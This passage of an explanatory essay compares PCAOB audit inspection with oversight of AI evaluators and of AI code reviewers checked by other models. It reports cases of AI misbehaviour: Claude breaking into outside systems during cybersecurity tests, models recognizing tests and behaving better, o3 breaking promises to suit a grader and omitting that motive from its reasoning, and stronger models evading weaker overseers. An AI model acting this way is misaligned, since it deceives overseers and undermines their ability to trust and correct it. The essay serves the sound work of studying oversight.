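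An earlier version of SB 813 would have had a commission write two standards for auditors to apply, a minimum one and a more demanding one, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. In the version that passed, the agency instead convenes working groups to help identify standards.

Other states have only got as far as bills or studies:

- In Ohio, House Bill 628 would create a licence for verifiers. The attorney general could grant and revoke it, according to the Libertarian Party of Ohio's *HB628*, which opposes the bill. The bill is in a House committee.
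- In Minnesota, HF 4544 would create a similar licence and a council in the commerce department to oversee it, according to track.mn's *HF4544*. FastDemocracy's *HF 4544* (2026) shows no action since April.
- Virginia has passed a law, but Tech Jack Solutions points out that it only tells a legislative commission to study whether such a framework is feasible.

In Congress, a discussion draft from June 2026 would also require verifiers to hold a licence, according to Digital Policy Alert's *House of Representatives members released discussion draft* (2026). Federal law could just as well override the state measures. A leaked bill drafted by Anthropic would override significant parts of state law, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

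### Europe's notifying authorities

The European Union's AI Act already provides for oversight of the companies that check AI systems. Some high-risk systems need a certificate from a "notified body", usually a private testing company, before they go on sale. Each member state has a notifying authority that decides which companies may issue certificates and then monitors them. The Act's amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets the authority demand a notified body's documents, including those the body got from the developer. If the body no longer meets the requirements, the authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation.

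On paper, the EU's oversight of notified bodies is the closest thing to a PCAOB for AI. But it covers products such as medical devices and certain biometric systems, and most developers of other high-risk systems may assess their own systems. General-purpose models like Claude fall under separate rules, which the European Commission's AI Office enforces without notified bodies.

The system has also hardly started. In 2025 the European Commission admitted that countries were late in designating authorities and assessment bodies, and that the detailed technical standards were missing. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then amended the Act so that the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply from December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2028. Team-NB, an association of bodies that certify medical devices, complains that almost two years for setting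 up national designation procedures went "largely unused". Its members need those designations to sell certificates, so it has a financial interest, but the Commission's account is much the same.

### METR reads Anthropic's risk report

Some second-order review of AI developers already exists, though no law requires it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed the dangers of the company's own models. One section argued that misalignment, meaning AI systems pursuing aims their developers don't want, was unlikely to lead to catastrophe. Its eight main claims included that the models were probably not hiding strong abilities, and that they were very unlikely to have severe misalignment that Anthropic had missed.

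METR's task was to judge that argument. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report, which contained examples that were not in the public version. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they did it before METR's team got employee-like access. They were in roughly the position of a PCAOB inspector who reads the audit file but can't interview the auditors.

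Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The withheld examples also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

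METR also wasn't confident that these methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Anthropic lists limitations that help explain why. Models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, and may behave better when they do. They may also have hidden abilities, or improve suddenly as they get larger. If any of this is true, the test results in the report will look more reassuring than they should, and a reviewer who has only the report can't tell.

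A reviewer in that position also can't see what the company has overlooked. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The search had missed some transcripts, and one of them contained a fourth incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company noticed the gap in August while preparing transcripts to share with METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no more cases as serious. A reviewer who read only the July disclosure could not have found the fourth incident, which came to light because Anthropic had to hand over the underlying records. This is only one case, but it fits the evidence that auditors do better work when they expect an inspector.

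The terms of the October review were much weaker than the PCAOB's. Anthropic could have redacted any part of it or stopped METR from publishing it. To its credit, Anthropic did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that its comments led only to minor changes, none to their conclusions. But an unused veto still matters, because the public sees only the reviews that companies allow to be published.

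### A deficiency finding, in all but name

An earlier METR review looks even more like an audit inspection. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in the report "inadequate to establish this". Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

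METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone, but later evidence, including its own tests of the model, led it to agree. Like Dennis McGowan's audit team, Anthropic reached its conclusion before it had enough evidence, though the conclusion held up. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so the finding seems to have had some effect.

In November METR published two reviews based on much deeper access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The second, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concerned how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative,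 saying it could help competitors. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

One difference between the public and private versions did become known. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version added that the company had plausibly exceeded that factor overall. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was consistent with that number, but most readers would have assumed a lower one.

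Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review, but the reviewers had seen little. The November reviewers saw a great deal and could publish only part of it. As evaluators get deeper access, outsiders will be less able to check their conclusions. Someone else would need to read the confidential evidence, and no body with authority over METR currently has the right to do so.

### Five features of the PCAOB

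The table compares the PCAOB's system with the two main arrangements for AI.

| Feature | Auditors of US listed companies | Evaluators of leading US AI developers | Notified bodies under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed standards | Yes | No. Illinois will use each developer's own framework | General requirements are law, but technical standards are late |
| Retained file | At least seven years | Developers have logs, but evaluators share no rule on what their own files must contain | Developers keep documents for ten years, and the authority can demand the notified body's |
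| Compulsory access | Yes, for both auditor and inspector | By agreement. Illinois requires an annual audit from 2028 | Yes, where a system needs a certificate |
| Public reports | Yes, without the companies' names | Often, but the developer may redact them | A public list of notified bodies, but no inspection reports on them |
| Power to bar | Yes | California will choose whom to designate, but developers needn't use them | Yes |

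AI evaluators do better than the PCAOB only in some aspects of public reporting. METR, for example, names the company, explains its reasoning and says how confident it is in its conclusions.

Compulsory access is weaker than it looks because the power to ask for a review may go unused, even at Anthropic. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of its directors, could have asked for an external review of the August report but had not. METR's reviews took place because Anthropic wanted them.

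### Whether a board would come too early

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, thinks it is premature to talk of auditing AI developers. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and that a model may simply have learned to do well on the tests. Companies' claims about safety are also too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra would rather have outsiders investigate the way scientists do, by forming hypotheses, looking for evidence and publishing as much of it as possible.

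This would apply even more to a board. A PCAOB inspector can tell Deloitte that it should have tested the controls over prices, because a standard requires it. If an inspector of AI evaluators thought that METR had run too few tests, the inspector could offer only an opinion, and METR's staff might well know more about the subject. The PCAOB could start with the accounting profession's existing standards, but AI evaluators have no standards for a board to adopt.

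Instead of a board, Cotra proposes that evaluators publish their evidence and methods, so that other scientists can judge them and companies will find it harder to get away with hiring friendly evaluators. This would work well for evidence that developers are willing to release, but Cotra concedes that redactions and limited staff will get in the way. METR's November assessment, published six weeks later, shows how serious these obstacles can be, because other scientists can't judge evidence that Anthropic has removed.

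Grading AI audits today would probably be premature, but a board could do some of its work without settled standards. METR didn't need them to notice that a missing answer was not a "no". An inspector could also check whether an evaluator kept its records, disclosed who paid for the work, and described the redacted evidence accurately. Those checks would catch carelessness and dishonesty, though not bad scientific judgment.

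Inspections would also be cheap because there are so few audits. The Illinois law probably covers only a handful of developers, so an inspector could read every file every year. If inspectors spot 80 percent of problems, as assumed earlier, a penalty of more than 1.25 times the money saved by skimping would deter an evaluator who cared only about money. At a large accounting firm, the penalty would have to exceed about 42 times the saving.

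However, having so few audits and auditors makes punishment harder. A deficiency rate based on five audits would mean almost nothing. And if only two or three organizations can properly evaluate the most capable models, a regulator will hesitate to bar one of them, even if its inspection record is poor.

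## AI systems that check other AI reviewers

METR's staff can read one company's risk report closely, but nobody has enough staff to read all the code that AI agents now write. Many software teams therefore have another AI model review each change before it goes live, and some researchers have added a model to check those reviews. That model does roughly what a PCAOB inspector does when judging an auditor's work.

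### A coder, a reviewer and an inspector

Suppose an online shop's discount codes keep working after they expire. An AI coding agent, the coder, writes a fix. Another model, the reviewer, reads the fix, perhaps runs some tests, and approves or rejects it. A third model, the inspector, reads the review and a log of what the reviewer did, and judges whether the decision was justified.

By analogy with a Part I.A finding, a deficiency at this level is an approval without adequate grounds, so the inspector doesn't have to decide whether the fix works. An approval based only on the coder's summary of the fix is deficient even if expired codes no longer work. If the reviewer tried an expired code, a valid one and one that expires at midnight in another time zone, its approval was probably well founded, even if the fix later fails for a reason nobody could have expected.

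Some approvals seem to be right by luck. For *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude models review 90 changes that AI agents had written for Django, a toolkit for building websites. All 90 changes passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Each model reviewed every change at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers. At low effort, Claude Opus 5.5 approved 33 of the 35 correct changes and 37 of the 55 wrong ones. It recorded no reasoning for 12 of the correct changes it approved and 6 of the wrong ones.

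The approvals without reasoning were right more often than the rest (12 of 18, compared with 21 of 52). Opus probably skips the reasoning when a change looks simple, and simple changes are more often correct. Anyone who judged the reviews only by outcomes might conclude that reasoning did harm. Opus may still have based the approvals without reasoning on reading the code or running a test, but an inspector would have good reason to examine those 18 reviews.

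A reviewer can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to choose the better of two answers, one of which contained a planted error. When a model chose correctly, another model checked whether its explanation identified the error. On a set of hard questions, the share of explanations that identified it ranged from 44 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. These estimates are rough (the interval for Gemini runs from 11 to 78 percent), and both models date from 2025.

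### How many errors survive two reviewers

Let *m*₁ be the share of errors that one reviewer misses, and *m*₂ the share of those missed errors that the next reviewer also misses. The share that survives both is

*m*₁ × *m*₂

If two AI reviewers each miss 20 percent of errors, and their misses are independent, 4 percent of errors get past both. But models with similar training tend to miss the same errors, and they may judge work that resembles their own more leniently. If the second reviewer misses 60 percent of the errors the first missed, 12 percent get past both, three times as many.

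Measured correlations between models' errors suggest a figure somewhere between these two. If both reviewers miss a share *m* of all errors, and *φ* is the correlation between their misses, then

*m*₂ = *m* + *φ* × (1 − *m*)

With *m* at 20 percent, the 60 percent in the example requires a correlation of 0.5. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports 0.39 among nine. Those correlations would leave about 7 and 10 percent of errors uncaught, respectively. Both papers measured wrong verdicts in general, not missed bugs, so these percentages are only a rough guide. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges Hossain and colleagues tested, even when different companies had made them.

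(Another 60 percent figure is easy to confuse with the one in the example. *Pramana* (2026) cites research by Kim and colleagues in which two models agreed about 60 percent of the time when both were wrong. That measures how often they gave the same wrong answer, not how often one model is wrong where the other is.)

Adding more reviewers soon stops helping if some errors are invisible to all of them. Suppose 11.1 percent of errors escape every reviewer, and each reviewer independently misses 10 percent of the rest. One reviewer then misses 20 percent of all errors, and two together miss 12 percent, as in the example. A third lowers this only to 11.2 percent, and adding more can't lower it below 11.1 percent. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) calls this limit a blind-spot ceiling. If all the misses were independent, three reviewers together would miss 0.8 percent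 of errors.

Real reviewers may miss far more than 20 percent of errors. In the Django experiment, Opus approved 67 percent of the wrong changes at low effort and 45 percent at high effort, and the smallest model, Haiku, approved 78 and 51 percent. But the labels are debatable. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original bug report may not have asked for the behavior that the stricter test checks, so some of these approvals may have been reasonable. (Shen and Zhang work for a company that makes a tool for this kind of review.)

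False alarms also add up. If the reviewer and the inspector each wrongly object to 6 percent of good changes, and either can block a change, together they will block almost 12 percent of good changes.

The formula applies whether the second model rereads the code or only inspects the review, but *m*₂ will differ. A model that rereads the shop's code might notice that discount codes expire at the wrong hour in Tokyo, while one that reads only the review can at best notice that nobody tested time zones.

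### When people review reviews

It may be easier to judge a critique than to write one, just as it is easier to check a solution than to find it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* with 32 graduates and five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. Some participants answered a question directly. Others saw two of those answers, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. Still others saw two answers and two critiques before answering.

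Accuracy rose at each level, but so did the total human effort. Wen and colleagues therefore compared the critiques of critiques with majority votes that took about the same effort. The last column below gives the best majority-vote result.

| Questions | Direct answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Best vote of equal effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66% | 83% | 91% | 87% |
| Chinese reading | 72% | 79% | 84% | 84% |
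| Civil service exam | 70% | 84% | 86% | 85% |
| Figure puzzles | 65% | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| English reading | 49% | 58% | 61% | 61% |

One question is worth 1.6 points, so the critiques of critiques beat the best vote by two or three questions in mathematics and by at most one elsewhere. Most of the improvement seems to come from having more people look at each question.

The participants also judged AI critiques of answers to questions that were too hard for most of them. On hard mathematics questions, they got 44 percent right alone, 69 percent when they could compare two AI answers, and 70 percent when they also saw AI critiques of those answers. Adding a further level of AI critiques lowered this to 66 percent. That further level reduced accuracy in three of the four combinations of subject and AI model.

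### When models review reviews

Models gained much less from reviewing each other's critiques. Wen and colleagues tried the same procedure with several models, including Qwen2.5 14B, a small model from 2024. When only one of the two inputs was right, Qwen gave the right answer 52 to 56 percent of the time, depending on the level. When both were wrong, it did so less than 2 percent of the time. Today's models are much better at exam questions, but any inspector that works only from the reviews will struggle to correct a mistake they all share.

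A more recent test, *CRJudgeBench* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026), is closer to the shop example. Models read a proposed code change and a reviewer's comment on it, then judged whether the comment was technically correct. They could search the project's code before answering. Of the 359 comments, 130 were wrong.

| Model | Wrong comments it caught | Correct comments it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 97% |
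| Claude Opus 5 | 12% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3, the best model without special training | 21% | 99% |
| Sentinel, a small model trained for this task | 38% | 99% |

The models accepted nearly everything. Claude Opus 5 missed 88 percent of wrong comments. If an inspector missed unfounded approvals at the same rate, it would cut the surviving errors in the shop example only from 20 percent to about 18 percent.

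Pan and colleagues made most of the wrong comments by altering correct ones, for example by changing "not used" to "used" or moving a comment to another part of the change. Real reviewers probably make subtler mistakes, which might be harder to catch. The benchmark also doesn't test approvals, and a bare approval makes few claims that an inspector could check.

How well an AI inspector judges a review depends a lot on the question it is given. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three models rated explanations of why a system had refused a request. When asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave 84 to 89 percent of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and their ratings barely separated good explanations from bad ones. When asked whether changing exactly the facts an explanation named would get the request approved, one of the models ranked a valid explanation above an invalid one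 about 96 percent of the time. The shop should therefore ask its inspector which test would have failed if expired codes still worked, and whether the reviewer ran it, instead of asking whether the review was good.

### A working three-layer system

The Chinese company DeepSeek has built all three layers for mathematical proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe a model that writes proofs, a verifier that lists the problems in each proof and scores it, and a meta-verifier that checks whether the listed problems exist and justify the score. They added the meta-verifier because a verifier trained only to match experts' scores could get full marks while inventing problems.

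During training, the verifier's reward was

*format* × *score* × *meta*

where *format* is 1 if the answer has the right layout, *score* measures how close the verifier came to the experts' score, and *meta* is the meta-verifier's mark for the analysis. Because the terms are multiplied, a correct score earns nothing if the meta-verifier gives the reasons behind it a zero.

The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier also assigned the quality ratings, so part of the rise may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier rates highly. Human experts graded the finished system's best proofs and gave it 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition in which the top human score was 90. This result shows that the whole system works, but not how much the meta-verifier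 contributed.

When DeepSeek later used the system to label new proofs automatically, the meta-verifier checked only the analyses that reported a problem. A proof passed if repeated analyses found no valid problem. This saves work, but nobody checks whether an approval had adequate grounds, just as nobody contests a clean audit inspection.

*Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys other attempts. In one, several models scored another model's verdicts and discarded those that scored below a threshold, which raised precision by more than 15 percent. Some of that gain comes from leaving the doubtful cases undecided. The shop could do the same, but a person would then have to handle the changes whose verdicts the inspector discarded.

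### Overseeing a stronger model

The models in these experiments were mostly not trying to deceive each other. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens when a weaker model oversees a stronger one that is trying to get past it. They had models play four games, and rated each model's skill as overseer and as opponent on the Elo scale used in chess. An overseer with rating *G* beats an opponent with rating *H* with probability

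1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

They then calculated how often oversight would succeed if a trusted model oversaw a somewhat stronger one, and that model, once trusted, oversaw an even stronger one. When the final model was 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, the best such chain succeeded 9.4 percent of the time in a simulated escape attempt, 10.0 percent in finding hidden flaws in code, 13.5 percent in the party game Mafia, and 51.7 percent in judging a debate, where a judge who guesses is right half the time.

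A chain like this works only if every step succeeds, so its chance of success is found by multiplying the success rates of the steps, whereas stacked reviewers fail only when all of them miss the problem. Adding steps to a chain can therefore lower its chance of success. Suppose skill in the game rises one for one with general ability, and the two sides are evenly matched when their ability is equal. A single step across a 400-point gap then succeeds 9 percent of the time. Two 200-point steps each succeed 24 percent of the time, so both succeed only 6 percent of the time. But if the overseer has a 400-point advantage at equal ability, a single step across the same gap succeeds 50 percent of the time, and two steps both succeed 58 percent of the time.

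Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and assumed that the steps in a chain are independent. Their opponents were also ordinary models instructed to play the part. The percentages are therefore rough, but the basic point is sound. An extra layer of oversight helps only if overseeing is easier than evading oversight.

### Deterrence and learning

Auditors do better work partly because a bad inspection can hurt their careers. An AI reviewer has no career, so it will handle the next change exactly as before unless people use the inspector's findings to retrain it or to adjust its instructions or settings. The threat of a bad inspection can still influence the people in charge, since a manager who has to answer for the findings has a reason to pick a better reviewer.

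The lesson about learning from findings holds better for models than for auditors. Deloitte had to search its other audits for a mistake that inspectors had found. A software team can add one line to the reviewer's instructions, such as "always test an expired code", and every copy of the reviewer will receive it at once. The team can also raise the effort setting. For Opus, going from low to medium effort caught 11 more of the 55 wrong changes, at about 41 cents for each extra catch and with no extra false alarms. (A bad instruction also reaches every copy at once.)

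Retraining on the findings is riskier, because the model may learn to please the grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents. Some documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI leaders who wanted honesty, and others described the reverse. The researchers then gave the copies a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

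| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader wanted. A code reviewer trained on an inspector's findings could similarly learn to do what it believes the inspector wants. If the inspector gives high marks to reviews that list many tests, the reviewer may learn to list many tests, whether or not they are the right ones. Some auditors seem to do something similar when they fill a file with documentation before an internal inspection. The o3 result comes from unfinished models with artificial beliefs, so it shows the danger is real but not how common it is in released products.

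### Recognizing a test

A model may recognize that it is being tested and behave better than usual, much as audit partners prepare for an internal inspection they can predict. Højmark and colleagues give examples in which a model took the situation for a test and chose what users wanted because it thought graders would reward that choice. They picked the examples by hand, so the examples don't show how often this happens. To reduce the problem, they trained the model to hold the false beliefs instead of just stating them in the test.

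Software teams have a simpler remedy than random selection, which is to inspect ordinary reviews after the AI reviewer has finished them. The reviewer then has no special test to recognize, and if the team inspects every review, the reviewer can't single out the inspected ones for extra effort. A model can still learn the inspector's habits, and this method doesn't help with situations that seldom arise in ordinary work.

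### Who writes the record

An AI inspector that reads only the reviewer's explanation depends as much as a PCAOB inspector does on a record written by the party under inspection, and explanations easily sway models. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports a test of 14 models. The models accepted answers they had called "definitely incorrect" 36 to 39 percent of the time when the answers came with a plausible explanation, and 10 percent of the time when the explanation was empty. Deliberately persuasive explanations worked no better on average than ordinary ones, so a reviewer can mislead an inspector without intent to deceive.

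A model's stated reasoning may also omit factors that affected its output. In another set of tests, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in their reasoning in 30 to 32 percent of cases, but acted to suit the grader in 39 to 42 percent. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that more elaborate instructions can lead a model to justify a wrong decision with persuasive reasons that don't reflect how it reached that decision.

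An AI reviewer's work is much easier to record reliably than a human auditor's, because the program that runs the reviewer can log every file it opens and every test it runs, with the time. As long as the reviewer can't write to this log, it can't backdate a test as the Carillion auditors did. If the reviewer reports that expired codes fail but the log contains no test of them, the inspector can record that as a finding.

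A log can also contain more than the review does. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes an AI system for reviewing scientific papers that was tested on 115 papers, each with one planted error, and found only 27 percent of the errors. The system had noted some of the errors it missed in its log but left them out of the final review. An inspector that read the log could catch those. But the inspector would still have to judge whether the reviewer ran the right tests, because a log shows only which ones it ran.

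The inspector could also gather its own evidence. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) describes weak models that check stronger coding agents using evidence such as a newly generated test, without trusting the agents' account. In the shop, the inspector could write a test with an expired code and run it. Audit inspectors avoid rechecking the original work like this, partly because it is expensive. Rechecking code often takes seconds, so there is less reason to keep inspection and rechecking separate.

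### Reviewing every case

Unlike audits, AI reviews are cheap enough that a company could inspect all of them. Reviews in the Django experiment cost an average of 0.2 to 12 cents each, depending on the model and effort setting. If inspecting a review costs about as much as reviewing a change, a company could inspect 10,000 reviews for at most about $1,200.

But reading every case doesn't make an inspector better at spotting problems. An inspector that can't detect time zone errors will miss them even if it reads 10,000 cases.

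An inspector that reads everything also produces more findings than people can easily handle. Suppose 500 of 10,000 approvals are unfounded, and the inspector catches 40 percent of them but also objects to 6 percent of the sound ones. It will report 770 findings, of which only 200 are right. A person who reads them all will waste about three quarters of their time, and may soon start to ignore the findings.

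### Running the same review again

A software team can run the same AI reviewer on the same change as often as it likes, whereas a board can't make an audit team forget a client and do the audit again. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a system for olympiad mathematics that accepts a solution only if its verifier passes it five times in a row. DeepSeek's system, at its most thorough, required 64 passes.

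Repeating a review works well against random lapses. If a reviewer has an even chance of missing an error each time, the error gets past five reviews only 3 percent of the time. Repetition doesn't help if the reviewer can't detect the error at all. Opus repeated 20 of its high-effort reviews and never changed its verdict. The sample is small, so the true rate of changed verdicts could be as high as 16 percent, but the result suggests that many of the misses were not random lapses.

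Changing one thing before the rerun is a better test of whether an approval had adequate grounds. The team could delete the line that checks the expiry date and ask for a new review. If the reviewer approves the broken version too, its approval of the original is very weak evidence that the original was correct. If it rejects the broken version, it can at least detect that fault, though perhaps not a subtler one. The team must keep the exact model, instructions and settings, because it would learn little about the original review from a rerun on an updated model.

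### Planting known errors

Ann tested Bob by secretly taking money from the till. A software team can test an AI reviewer in a similar way, by planting thousands of errors and counting how many it misses. With 1,000 planted errors, the team can estimate the reviewer's miss rate on those errors to within about 3 percentage points.

The differences between AI reviewers are often much larger than that. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested systems on scientific papers with planted errors of varying subtlety. The strongest systems found 57 to 73 percent of the subtlest errors. The weakest found less than 5 percent even of the blatant ones, so nobody should need an inspector to reject them.

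A reviewer's miss rate on planted errors can differ from its miss rate on real ones. Li and colleagues found that judges missed errors written by a Claude model up to 40 percentage points more often than errors of similar rated subtlety written by GPT-4o. The judges' ranking mostly stayed the same whichever model wrote the errors, so planted errors are better for comparing reviewers than for predicting how many real errors they will miss.

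Scoring can also misrepresent how well a reviewer performs. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) planted five errors in each of 30 documents and counted every other finding as a false alarm, even if it identified a real fault already in the document, so a good reviewer could score too low. It also gave reviewers credit for pointing to the right place without saying what was wrong, which could raise a vague reviewer's score too much.

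To test the inspector, the team has to plant bad reviews. The easy way is to attach an approval to a change known to be wrong, but this only tests whether the inspector catches wrong approvals. To test whether it catches approvals that were right by luck, the team needs a correct change with a review that skipped an essential check, and people have to agree on which checks were essential. DeepSeek had mathematicians grade the verifier's analyses, which is slow and expensive.

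*Pramana* points out that measuring a judge's accuracy requires correct answers, which in hard cases may have to come from a stronger judge whose accuracy must also be measured. Planted errors avoid this problem because whoever plants them already knows the answers, but they test the judge only on the kinds of error someone thought to plant.
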